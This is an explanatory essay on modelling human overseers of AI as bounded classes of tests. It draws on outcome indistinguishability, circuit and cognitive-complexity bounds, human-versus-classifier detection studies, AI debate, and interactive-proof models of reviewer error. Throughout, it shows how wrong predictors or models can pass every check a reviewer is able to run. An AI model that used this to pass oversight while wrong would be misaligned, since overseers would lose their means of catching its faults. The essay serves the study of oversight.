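# Can human overseers be modelled as a fixed class of bounded tests?

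## What a guarantee against a class of tests promises

Human oversight of an AI system often consists of people checking its output. A doctor looks over a risk score, or a reviewer reads an answer and decides whether to accept it. Theoretical computer science has a family of results about this kind of checking. Each proves that no test in a class fixed in advance can find a fault in the system's output, up to some small error. The proof does not cover tests outside the class, so it matters for oversight only to the extent that human checkers resemble the tests in it.

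In the standard example, from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a medical board audits a program that estimates each patient's chance of living another five years under a given treatment. The board receives historical patient files, each with an outcome of survival or death. The outcomes are either all real or all simulated from the program's estimates, so that a patient with an estimate of 0.7 "survives" with probability 0.7. The program passes if the board cannot tell whether the outcomes are real or simulated. Mathematically, the board is one member of a class of tests.

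Comparing real outcomes with simulated ones makes it possible to audit a probability without knowing its true value. That value is hard to find because each patient provides only one outcome, surviving five years or not. The board can group similar patients and count survivors if the files hold only a few facts, such as age and the shape of a tumour. But if the files hold a whole genome, every patient is different and there are no groups to count. Records of outcomes cannot even show whether a patient's true chance was ever anything other than 0 or 1.

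### The definition

A predictor is a function that assigns each case a probability of an outcome; write p(i) for the probability it assigns to case i. A test, which most of the literature calls a distinguisher, is a procedure that takes a case and an outcome and returns 1 (it "accepts") or 0. It accepts real outcomes at some rate, and outcomes simulated by the predictor at some possibly different rate. The difference between the two rates is the test's advantage. Given a class of tests 𝒜 and a tolerance ε, the predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* if every test A in 𝒜 satisfies

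| Pr(A(i, o) = 1) − Pr(A(i, õ) = 1) | ≤ ε

where o is the real outcome for a randomly drawn case i, and õ is a simulated outcome that equals 1 with probability p(i).

When a distinguisher accepts, it isn't approving the predictor, because neither answer counts as a pass. This differs from the tests in the older literature on weather forecasting, which a good forecast is supposed to pass. One example from Dwork and colleagues compares the outcome rates of two groups and returns 1 more often the closer the rates are. If the real rates are far apart, a predictor that makes them equal will get more 1s than the real data, and that counts against it.

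Versions of the definition differ in what the board sees besides files and outcomes. In the basic version, it never sees the program's estimates. In the next, each file comes with the estimate for that patient. Of two stronger versions, one lets the board query the program about any patient, and the other lets it read the program's code.

### Two groups of patients

Suppose that half the patients are under 60 and survive at a rate of 0.8, while the older half survive at a rate of 0.4. The predictor assigns every patient a survival probability of 0.6. The test "the patient survived" accepts real files at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 and simulated files at the same rate, so its advantage is 0. The test "the patient survived and is under 60" accepts real files at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and simulated files at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so its advantage is 0.1. At a tolerance of 0.05, the same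 predictor on the same patients satisfies the definition for a class that contains only the first test and violates it for a class that contains both.

Seeing the estimates would not help the board here, since every file carries the same 0.6, but it can help the board detect other mistakes. A worse predictor might have the groups backwards, giving 0.4 to the young and 0.8 to the old. The test "survived" would still have advantage 0. But a board that sees the estimates can use the test "survived, and the estimate was 0.8", which accepts 0.2 of the real files and 0.4 of the simulated ones. The board can run that test without suspecting that the mistake involves age.

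The tolerance also matters because it can allow large errors in small groups. The error in a group's average prediction equals the advantage of the matching test divided by the group's share of all patients. For the younger half, that is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, the gap between 0.8 and 0.6. If the group were 1% of patients, the same error would produce an advantage of only 0.002. At a tolerance of 0.05, the definition puts no limit on the average error for a group with less than 5% of patients.

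### How to build such a predictor

Dwork and colleagues give a procedure that works for any class of tests. It starts with the same probability for everyone (they use one half) and computes each test's advantage. If some test's advantage exceeds ε, the procedure shifts the predictions by half that advantage, in the direction that narrows the gap, on the cases where the test's answer depends on the outcome. It keeps every prediction between 0 and 1, and repeats the check and adjustment until no test's advantage exceeds ε.

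We can run this loop on the two groups, starting from a prediction of 0.6 for everyone, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a class that holds just the two tests above. The age test succeeds three times in a row, which raises the prediction for younger patients to about 0.716. The predictor now simulates too many survivors overall, so the plain "survived" test, which had no advantage at the start, succeeds as well, and everyone's prediction drops by about 0.03. After one more correction for younger patients, both tests have an advantage below 0.05 and the loop stops, with predictions of roughly 0.715 for patients under 60 and 0.571 for the rest.

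The result is still a poor predictor, because it overstates the older patients' chances by 17 percentage points. The test "survived and is 60 or over" would expose this, with a gap of about 0.086 between real and simulated files. But that test was never in the class, so the loop could not respond to it. Someone has to choose the class before the loop starts, because the loop corrects only the faults that its tests reveal and stops when they reveal no more.

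The loop always stops, because each correction lowers the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least 3ε²/4, and that distance never exceeds 1. So there can be at most 4/(3ε²) corrections, or 533 at a tolerance of 0.05. Rothblum, one of Dwork's co-authors, notes in the survey *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* that the number of recorded outcomes the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. However, the finished predictor contains a copy of every test that led to a correction, which is one reason classes of complicated tests require more computation.

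Later work still requires the class of tests to be fixed first. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove such a guarantee for language models that are recurrent neural networks. They use standard training, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and try two model sizes. With probability at least 0.9, no test below a chosen size that reads k tokens at a time can distinguish the resulting model's continuations from real ones with an advantage above ε. Nobody has to list the tests or know what they are, but their size limit must be chosen before training because it determines how large the model must be. The tests compare the model's output with the training text, so a model that reproduces the errors in that text at the same rate would pass.

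Under a theorem from 2009, one first chooses any limit on the size of the tests, and there is then a predictor that withstands them but is larger than they are. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) loosens this order by letting the limit depend on the function the predictor imitates. It shows that a predictor can then withstand tests polynomially larger than itself, though the limit must stay below a ceiling that does not depend on the function.

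### Wrong models that pass

The 17-point error came from a class with only two tests. A rich enough class removes many such errors, but Dwork and colleagues describe a case where the class contains every efficient test and the predictor is still wrong about everyone. Half the people are certain to have the outcome, half are certain not to, and no efficient procedure can tell which are which. A predictor that gives each person a 50% chance then passes every efficient test, though each prediction is off by 50 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues say their method can produce an "incorrect model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection".

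If the class includes a test "survived and belongs to S" for every possible set S of patients, only a predictor close to the true probabilities can pass every test. But most of those sets have no description short enough for anyone to apply. No checker could run the tests for those sets, so a class that includes them is no longer a model of a checker.

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the guarantee from yes-or-no outcomes to richer ones, such as each day's rainfall in all 50 US states, without assuming anything about how the weather arises. Its forecasts pass an infinite collection of tests of average rainfall and of how rainfall in one state varies with rainfall in another. The paper states that this does not guarantee statistical closeness to the truth, and its construction suggests how large the difference can be. Each day's forecast is a probability distribution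 over just 51 possible rainfall maps. Anyone with that list could discredit the forecast on almost any day by checking whether the day's actual rainfall was on it. The tests in the class cannot make that check because they depend only on the forecast's means and covariances.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an earlier, informal version of this idea in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article about advanced AI on the online encyclopedia Arbital. He calls an agent efficient "relative to you" in a domain if you can never systematically predict its errors in advance. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you should not expect to know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning as you and correct for it. The nearest familiar case is the price of a heavily traded share.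 The price can be badly wrong, but very few people can reliably say in which direction.

In the terms used here, the class of tests is whatever you can predict, so whether an agent counts as efficient depends on the observer. In Arbital's chess example, an ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient because it will make no mistake that the player could recognise. The claim may fail for a grandmaster with hours to think. For actions, efficiency means that the agent's strategy always achieves the agent's goals at least as well as the best strategy you can come up with.

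The informal definition gives no reason to believe that a given system satisfies it. Outcome indistinguishability comes with a method of construction, a tolerance and a stated population of cases, whereas efficiency rests on the expectation that a sufficiently capable agent can think of anything you can. One commenter on the Arbital page objects that this is more than most arguments need, since people who discuss AI usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in some ways but not all. The person replying concedes that efficiency is a very strong property and that people often assume it when something weaker would do. This matters for oversight because, if a system is efficient relative to its overseers in only some domains, they can still predict some of its errors in the others.

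### Finding no fault and catching a fault

Suppose someone models the medical board as a class of tests. The claim they want to prove determines which features of the board the class must capture.

They may want to show that the board will find no fault. The class must then contain every test the board could run, including tests nobody has thought of yet, so it needs an upper bound on human ability. Overestimating the board makes the predictor harder to build, but the conclusion still holds because a predictor that passes the tests of much stronger checkers also passes the board's. Underestimating the board can invalidate the proof. For example, the predictor with 0.715 and 0.571 would pass both tests in the class above, but any board member who looked at the older patients separately could refute it.

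Alternatively, they may want to show that the board *will* catch a fault, as anyone who relies on human review expects. The proof then needs a lower bound on ability, meaning at least one successful test that the board can be relied on to carry out, not just one it could carry out in principle. The original predictor, with 0.6 for everyone, gets caught only if somebody splits the files by age and then reads enough of them to tell a rate of 0.4 from 0.3. Underestimating people is safe in this argument, but overestimating them is dangerous. It is therefore reckless here to assume a tireless reviewer who can run any short computation, although that assumption is cautious in the first argument.

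*The Complexity of Human Computation* (2017) puts both bounds into a single cryptographic model. It studies what people can compute in their heads, for instance to produce passwords, that an attacker cannot break after seeing a limited number of examples. The model needs a lower bound on what the user can do, meaning functions that people really can compute unaided. It also sets an upper bound on the attacker, who is a human with a computer that can run for 10²⁴ steps, or about 30 million years at a billion steps a second. This limit is deliberately far beyond any real attacker, which makes the security claim safer. Overestimating the user would defeat the purpose of the scheme, because people might not be able to use it.

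The lower bound is easier to establish for automated audits, because the auditor can build the test. In *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026), the test is a classifier that the auditor trains on held-out data to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, so the auditor can clearly run it. With a human board, someone would have to show that the board can run the test, unless the proof treats human judgment as a black box and assumes neither a minimum nor a maximum ability.

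A guarantee that reviewers will find no fault is good news if their tests cover the errors that matter. If the tests miss an important error, the guarantee means reviewers would respond in almost the same way whether or not the error was there, so their approval is no evidence that it is absent.

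## People as polynomial-size circuits

The safest way to ensure that a class of tests covers human reviewers is to choose one so broad that no reviewer could fall outside it. Theoretical computer scientists usually choose polynomial-size circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates (AND, OR, NOT) that takes the bits of a case and an outcome as input and returns 1 or 0. Each circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a test that handles cases of every length is a family of circuits, one for each length n. The family has polynomial size if the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

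### From brains to circuits

A brain is a finite physical system, and a person's verdict on a file depends on the state of their brain and on what they read. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, an ordinary computer can simulate any such system with at most a polynomial slowdown. A program that runs for T steps corresponds to a circuit whose size is polynomial in T. If all this is right, every human judgment about a file is the output of some polynomial-size circuit.

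The thesis is a widely held but unproven belief about physics. *Tractable Cognition* (van Rooij, 2003), a dissertation on complexity theory in psychology, relies on a closely related claim, the invariance thesis, which holds that the times two "reasonable" machines need for the same problem differ by at most a polynomial amount. Neural networks count as reasonable, but machines that perform arbitrarily many computations at once do not. Van Rooij puts quantum computers in the second group, so the argument also assumes that the brain is not a large quantum computer.

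The brain works in parallel, but van Rooij points out that a machine with S processing channels is at most S times faster than a machine with one. If the brain had 10¹⁵ channels, a search through every subset of a list could handle only about 50 more items in the same time, since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵.

The guarantee concerns only which files a reviewer accepts, so it is enough that some circuit of the right size accepts the same ones. Some psychologists object that thinking is not computation, but the guarantee does not require it to be.

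### The tractable cognition thesis

Cognitive scientists use a similar idea to rule out theories of the mind. The tractable cognition thesis holds that people can compute only functions computable in a realistic amount of time and memory. Its most common form, which van Rooij calls the P-Cognition thesis and credits to Marcello Frixione, defines "realistic" as polynomial time.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the difference with a salad bar. A customer who rates 30 ingredients separately and takes the good ones needs 30 steps. But flavours interact, and a customer who wants the best combination has more than a billion salads to consider. At one salad a second, this takes 34 years, and each extra ingredient doubles the time.

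The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that everyday reasoning cannot rest on formal logic, because checking a set of beliefs for consistency is NP-hard. A fast way to check consistency would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody has found such a method.

Van Rooij thinks the polynomial version is too strict and could lead psychologists to discard true theories. She defends an alternative based on fixed-parameter tractability in the dissertation and in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008). A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and k measures some feature of the input, such as the number of items to remove. The function f may grow exponentially, but the running time stays manageable if k is small in practice.

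Her main example is Vertex Cover, a version of which could easily come up in a review. A report contains 100 statements, some pairs of which contradict each other, and the reviewer wants to know whether deleting at most k statements would remove every contradiction. The problem is NP-hard. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ sets of statements at 10,000 steps a second would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ years.

If k is small, a much faster method is to pick any contradiction, try deleting each of its two statements in turn, and repeat with the contradictions that remain until k statements have been deleted. This works because at least one statement in each contradiction must be deleted, and it gives at most 2ᵏ combinations, however long the report is. At the same speed, van Rooij's figures for an input of size 100 are about 10 seconds for k = 10 and about three hours for k = 20. For k = 2, there are at most four combinations,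 which a person can check by hand.

A small parameter does not always help. In the Dominating Set problem, the task is to find k people in a group of, say, 100 such that everyone else knows at least one of them. This problem probably has no comparable shortcut. At 10,000 sets a second, checking every set of 10 people would take about 55 years, and checking every set of 20 would take more than a billion years.

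It is less clear how well the revised thesis fits real people. Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, apply it to a leading theory of how people match analogies. According to *Why is a raven like a writing desk?*, a later thesis on the subject, the theory becomes tractable when the analogy involves few objects, which predicts that people do well with few objects and worse with more. Reasoning about other people's beliefs fits the revised thesis less well. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, found that their model of such reasoning stays intractable for most choices of small parameters, although people seem to reason this way every day. The review *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several cases in which the polynomial version of the thesis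 fails and the fixed-parameter version succeeds, but also a social-reasoning task whose theoretical difficulty does not match how hard people find it.

The choice between the two versions matters less for a class of tests than it does in psychology. If k never exceeds 10, then 2ᵏ never exceeds 1,024, and a polynomial multiplied by a constant is still a polynomial. The class also contains the rules of thumb that people often use. Stenseke finds that most of the problems ethical theories pose are intractable to solve exactly, so a reviewer who has to judge which of two plans has better consequences will use some shortcut, and that shortcut is then the test.

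### One brain at one size

"Polynomial" describes how the size of a circuit family grows with the length of the input, but a reviewer has one brain and reads files of limited length. A family with 10¹⁰⁰ · n gates is polynomial, while one with 2^(n/1000) gates is not, even though it needs only 1,024 gates for a file of 10,000 bits. At any single input length, a polynomial bound rules out no circuit, so a usable guarantee needs to specify a number of gates.

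Common estimates put the number of synapses in a human brain between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. One gate per synapse, at the top of that range, gives a first estimate of s = 10¹⁵ gates. This is probably too low, because a circuit has no loops and needs a separate gate each time a synapse acts. If every synapse acted once a second during a ten-minute review, the circuit would need 6 × 10¹⁷ gates. But the smaller figure is enough to show the problem.

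With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the correction loop from the previous section makes at most 4/(3ε²), or about 13,300, corrections, and the finished predictor contains a copy of the test that prompted each one. At 10¹⁵ gates per test, the predictor could need about 10¹⁹ gates, 10,000 times as many as the circuit for the brain whose tests it has to pass. A theorem by Dwork and colleagues gives the same order of magnitude, O(s/ε²), whether or not the tests have access to the predictor's estimates. The bound does not depend on how complicated the disease is.

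The bound is far larger if reviewers may also query the program about patients of their choice. Dwork and colleagues give a size of s · q^O(1/ε²) for tests that make q such queries. With two queries and the unstated constant in the exponent set to 1, the size has more than 3,000 digits. They also show that, under plausible assumptions, no construction can achieve a size polynomial in s and 1/ε.

Data is a problem even without queries. The number of recorded cases the loop needs grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Specifying a circuit of s gates takes roughly s · log₂ s bits, or 5 × 10¹⁶ bits here, so the class has about 2 to the power 5 × 10¹⁶ members. The standard counting bound divides the logarithm of this number by ε², which gives about 5 × 10²⁰ cases, ignoring constants. Only around 10¹¹ people have ever lived. The bound is a sufficient number of cases, and a well-behaved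 disease might need fewer, but no hospital could invoke the guarantee on that basis, even if the class contains every reviewer.

### What a smaller class leaves out

We can also work backwards from a realistic amount of data to the class of tests it supports. With a million patient files and a tolerance of 0.05, the same rule allows about 2,500 bits per test, enough for circuits of roughly 300 gates. Longer files reduce the number of gates, because each gate then has more possible inputs and takes more bits to describe.

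Checking "the patient survived and is under 60" takes fewer than ten gates, but 300 gates are far too few to read a scan or a page of a doctor's notes. If the predictor doesn't use something that a radiologist sees at a glance, it can pass every 300-gate test and still fail the radiologist's.

Instead of counting gates, we can limit a class of tests by fixing a set of features in advance and allowing only tests that combine them in simple ways, which needs far less data. Whether such a class covers real reviewers depends on what people can learn, which has to be measured.

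The circuit model deals well with experience. Because the definition allows a separate circuit for each input length, a designer can wire any fixed information into the gates. Complexity theorists call this information "advice". A doctor who remembers thousands of earlier patients, or knows that two particular drugs interact badly, corresponds to a circuit with those facts built in, as long as they fit within the gate limit.

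Advice cannot supply facts about a case that are missing from the file. Suppose two patients have identical files, but the doctor noticed that one of them could barely walk into the room. A circuit must give the same answer for both patients, however much advice it contains, while the doctor can give different answers. Dwork and colleagues state that the tests receive only the recorded representation of a person, and that the real outcome may depend on more than that. A doctor who has met the patient therefore falls outside the class, however large the circuits are allowed to be.

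### How human tests compare with machine tests

Experiments on telling people from machines give some idea of where human tests lie within such a class. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, including image captioning, word association and conversation. In 72,191 trials, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges then judged whether an answer came from a person or a machine.

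Each judge is a test in the sense used here, with human answers in place of real outcomes and machine answers in place of simulated ones. The advantage is the rate at which judges call human answers human, minus the rate at which they call machine answers human. For two of the tasks, the figures are:

| Task and judge | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
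| Captions, human judges | 67% | 46% | 0.13 |
| Captions, trained classifier | 72% | 83% | 0.55 |
| Conversation, human judges | 66% | 47% | 0.13 |
| Conversation, trained classifier | 65% | 67% | 0.32 |

The human judges' advantage on word association was only 0.05. *Can You Spot the Bot?*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, reports that the judges recognised 47% of machine answers, while the classifiers recognised 91%.

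The classifiers were simple and were trained on numerical summaries of the text that a language model produced. The caption classifier never saw the images, and the conversation classifier read single sentences while people read whole conversations. These tests use far fewer than 10¹⁵ gates, yet the average judge does not carry them out. A caption writer that had to withstand every circuit of 10¹⁵ gates would mostly be defending against tests that no human judge applies.

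Much of the gap comes from training. The classifiers had learned from many labelled answers, while the judges in the main experiment had no feedback. In a follow-up, people received feedback on a small number of examples. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifiers on equally few examples, people did better on captions, the classifiers did better on word association, and the two were about level on conversation.

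People also seem to run different tests from the classifiers, not just weaker versions of the same ones. In the conversation task, a chatbot called Blenderbot was the hardest for human judges to detect and the easiest for the classifier, which a difference in strength alone can't explain. Average scores also don't show how well the best judges do, and a guarantee against a class of tests has to hold against the best test in it. A group of 33 AI experts recognised machine answers more often than other people did, though they were no better at recognising human ones.

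The judges did far better when they could ask the questions. In live chats with a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, they identified the machine every time. They sometimes missed a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed, but they caught it more often as the conversation grew longer. These models are now old, so the comparison between judges is more informative than the detection rates.

Passing a Turing test is also different from being indistinguishable from a human. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes another live experiment, in which judges chatted with a person and a machine and had to pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a persona, so it did very well by Turing's standard. But a judge who reversed every answer would have been right 73% of the time, which means the judges were telling the two apart and attaching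 the wrong labels. Llama 3.1, which they picked 56% of the time, was closer to indistinguishable.

### Capability relative to an evaluator

Because results depend so much on the judge, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) propose in *Pseudointelligence* to make the judge part of the definition of a capability. They compare this to a coin toss, which is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye but not for someone with sensors and a fast computer. They argue that a claim that a model can do something likewise has meaning only relative to a stated class of evaluators.

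In their definition, a capability is a probability distribution over acceptable answers to each question. An evaluator asks r rounds of questions of a black box, which contains either the model or the true capability, then accepts or rejects it. Later questions may depend on earlier answers. The model learns from m examples of the capability and the evaluator from n separate ones. A method of training models is *pseudointelligent* against a class of evaluators if, for every evaluator in the class, the acceptance rates for the model and the true capability differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

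This has the same form as outcome indistinguishability, except that the evaluator asks questions and is trained. Training the evaluator fits the caption experiment, where the classifiers lost their lead once they had as few examples as people. It also matters that the evaluator learns from separate examples. If a developer derives it directly from the finished model, as when a model grades its own answers, it may share the model's mistakes, so its approval does not establish pseudointelligence.

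Murty and colleagues offer a framework and leave provable bounds, such as how n must grow with m, to later work. They do not say which class human evaluators belong to, but they identify quantities that someone could measure in those evaluators, including r, the number of rounds of questions. A person with an afternoon to read a stack of files is likely to run out of rounds long before any limit on the number of gates matters.

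## People as testers with a small budget

Some models of the human checker drop the limit on gates and instead limit how much the person reads or asks.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of the debate the judge needs to read. The debaters argue over whether a function f gives yes or no on an input of n bits. Both know the input and take turns writing messages. The judge then reads single bits of the input or the messages, choosing each one based on the bits already read. The *debate query complexity* of f is the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the right answer, provided the debater arguing for that answer plays well.

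The main technique is cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes f. The other, Bob, either accepts these values or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its value and its two inputs. If the circuit has s gates, the name takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in all. For a shallow circuit, the debaters can instead take turns tracing a path from the output down to a single input bit, which takes one query per level and one more for the input.

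The judge cannot manage with many fewer bits. Each bit has two possible values, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can follow at most 2^ℓ paths through the material, and together these paths reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions. If f depends on all n input bits, some path must reach each of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. A judge who picks bits at random and may be wrong a third of the time still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

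Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that the problems a judge can settle with O(log n) queries are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and some advice for each input length. Debate with a polynomial-size judge who reads everything covers the same problems, so reading only a few bits doesn't reduce the range of problems a judge can settle.

For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a lower bound of around 20 queries, however complex the problem. If the circuit has a trillion gates, the square of the input length, cross-examination takes 43 queries, which is still very few.

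But 43 bits may be a poor measure of the work involved. Forty of them are an address, and software could use almost no computation to open the right page for a person. The judge has to evaluate the last three, which is easy only because the disputed step is a single logic gate. In a medical argument, the disputed step might take a specialist a day to assess. In the model, the judge also never misreads a bit, but someone who reads each bit correctly 99% of the time will get all 43 right only 65% of the time.

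The model gives the debaters unlimited computing power and does not count the length of the transcript, so Alice may have to write out a trillion values. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens with weaker debaters, with questions that need human value judgments, and with real language models. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) study the questions that need value judgments and find that the number of human judgments needed depends on how sensitive the argument is to errors in its steps.

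### Reading several cases together

Outcome indistinguishability, as defined earlier, limits the advantage of a test that sees only one case. A reviewer with a stack of files can compare them, which may make a weak test stronger. Dwork and colleagues bound the gain with a standard argument from cryptography.

Take ten files with real outcomes and replace those outcomes with simulated ones, one file at a time. Let P₀ be the reviewer's acceptance rate for the stack with only real outcomes, and Pⱼ the rate after j replacements. The reviewer's advantage is the distance between P₀ and P₁₀, which cannot exceed the sum of the ten individual shifts. At each replacement the other nine files stay the same. If we treat them as fixed, what remains is a test of a single file. If the class contains that test, the replacement shifts the acceptance rate by at most ε. For k independently drawn files, this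 gives

| P₀ − Pₖ | ≤ kε

With ε = 0.02 and k = 10, the reviewer's advantage is at most 0.2.

The condition about fixing the other files is easy to violate. The earlier class had just two tests, "survived" and "survived and is under 60", and the flawed predictor passed both. Suppose a reviewer reads two files and accepts if the older patient survived and the younger one died. If one file is fixed as a 59-year-old who died, the remaining test is "survived and is 60 or over". This test exposes the predictor's flaw but is not in the class, so the bound does not apply. The class of all circuits up to a given size avoids this problem as long as the circuit that reads all ten files fits within the limit, because fixing nine of those files never makes the circuit larger.

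How close a reviewer gets to the ceiling depends on the predictor's fault. Suppose patients survive at a rate of 0.52 and the predictor simulates 0.50. A reviewer who reads ten files and accepts when at least six patients survived has an advantage of only about 0.05. Suppose instead that 4% of patients have a disease nobody survives, and the predictor gives them a 50% chance of survival. Then 2% of simulated files show a survivor of that disease, but no real file does. A reviewer who checks ten files for at least one such survivor has an advantage of 0.18, close to the ceiling of 0.2.

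At ε = 0.02, the bound reaches 1 after 50 files and no longer limits the reader's advantage. Keeping the advantage of someone who reads 200 files below 0.1 requires a predictor with ε = 0.0005, which raises the limit on corrections in the construction described earlier from about 3,300 to more than five million. For the same guarantee, the limit is much lower if the person reads only a few files.

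### A reviewer who can botch a check

The kε bound helps to show that a reviewer will find no fault. Someone who relies on the reviewer to catch faults needs a different kind of result, one that allows for human error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) provides one for a person who questions a language model about a single claim.

The claim and the records it refers to stay fixed. In each round the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. Passed checks add evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If the person runs out of rounds first, they reject the claim by default. Clarifying questions use up rounds without adding evidence.

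Two numbers describe the quality of a check. The first, q, is an upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The second, c, is a lower bound on the probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case every botched check passes, so the overall probability that a false claim passes is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

With q = 0.2 and c = 0.985, for example, q̄ is 0.212. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, or about 4.7. If the reviewer wants to accept a false claim at most 10% of the time (δ = 0.1), the threshold is 1/δ = 10, which takes two passed checks to reach.

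If the claim is false, each round either multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄, with probability at most q̄, or reduces it to zero, so the evidence does not grow on average. A false claim therefore has at most a probability δ of ever reaching the threshold 1/δ, just as a gambler who starts with £1 and plays games that are never in their favour has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding £10. This bound holds however the model adapts its answers and whenever the reviewer stops, as long as acceptance still requires reaching the threshold. The evidence is not the probability that the claim is true, which would also depend on how common false claims are.

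A true claim can also fail, because an honest model may give an inadequate answer or the person may misread a good one. If a is a lower bound on the probability of an adequate answer, a true claim survives each round with probability at least a · c. If K passes are enough to reach the threshold, the claim is accepted within K rounds with probability at least (a · c)^K. The rounds need not be independent, but the bounds a and c must hold whatever happened earlier in the review.

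More rounds therefore reduce false acceptances but increase the risk of rejecting true claims. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work through an example in which q is 0.2, the model always answers adequately, and the person's reliability starts at 0.985 and drops by 0.001 per round. The review needs at least two rounds to accept at most 10% of false claims, and can have no more than eleven if it is to reject at most 20% of true ones. If reviewers are less reliable or checks are weaker, the minimum can exceed the maximum, and no number of rounds meets both targets.

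### Checking a conference schedule

The running example shows how quickly this can happen. A language model generates a conference schedule with ten sessions, along with the claim that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists J = 100 requirements. Ten cover the availability of each session, and the other 90 cover the 45 pairs of sessions, with one requirement per pair against needing the same room at the same time and one against needing the same speaker. In each round the organiser draws one requirement at random and checks the relevant entries against the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, a draw finds a violated requirement with probability at least 1/J, or 0.01, so q is 0.99.

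If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.991 and each pass adds less than 1% to the evidence, so it takes 332 passes in a row to reach the threshold for δ = 0.05. If the organiser also draws at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows up suspicions from the conversation, the number rises to 1,663, because only the random draws have a known chance of finding a conflict.

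The organiser in the example has time for 20 rounds, so the procedure rejects every schedule, even good ones. Dropping the threshold and accepting any schedule that passes 20 random checks would not help much, because a schedule with a single conflict could pass 83% of the time.

Extra time alone would not solve the problem either. At 90% reliability, the guaranteed chance that a good schedule survives 332 rounds is less than one in a trillion. To guarantee an 80% chance, the organiser could make no more than about one mistake in 1,350 checks, even if the model's answers were always adequate. An organiser who made no mistakes could settle the question by going through all 100 requirements once, but that is a different procedure and needs its own analysis of human error.

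### Effort, load and fatigue

Where the reliability c comes from is a question about people, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc offer only an illustrative formula:

c = f(e, x) · exp(−ℓ / r(x))

Here e is the effort spent on the check, x is the reviewer's expertise, including access to tools, and ℓ is the load, meaning how much the person must read and keep in mind. The functions f and r never decrease as expertise grows, and f never decreases as effort grows. The model represents fatigue as a limit on the number of rounds. If total effort is fixed, a longer review also leaves less effort for each check, so a true claim faces more checks and is more likely to fail each one.

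The formula suggests when it pays to divide a review into small checks. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two 20 × 20 matrices. A reviewer could redo the whole multiplication, with a calculating tool, or run a shorter test five times. The shorter test, known as Freivalds' check, multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc set targets of 5% for false acceptance and 10% for rejecting a true product:

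| Review | False acceptance, at most | True acceptance, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five short checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five short checks meet both targets. Four would accept too many wrong products, and six would reject too many right ones.

However, these numbers rest on assumed loads of 0.20 for the full multiplication and at most 0.014 for each short check. If the load for the full multiplication were 0.10, it too would meet both targets. Nobody measured how hard either task is for a person.

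No human took part in the paper's simulations either, so the human reliability that the theorems need remains unmeasured. A second language model played the reviewer and ran neither the prescribed checks nor the threshold rule. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. It accepted 15% of the wrong initial answers and 67% of the right ones unchanged. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair did worse than chance, with Haiku accepting 32% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones.

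### One step per judge

In an older experiment, William Saunders and co-workers at the research organisation Ought (2020) had people check small pieces of an argument, a method they called factored evaluation. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Each step went to several judges, who saw none of the other steps and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed.

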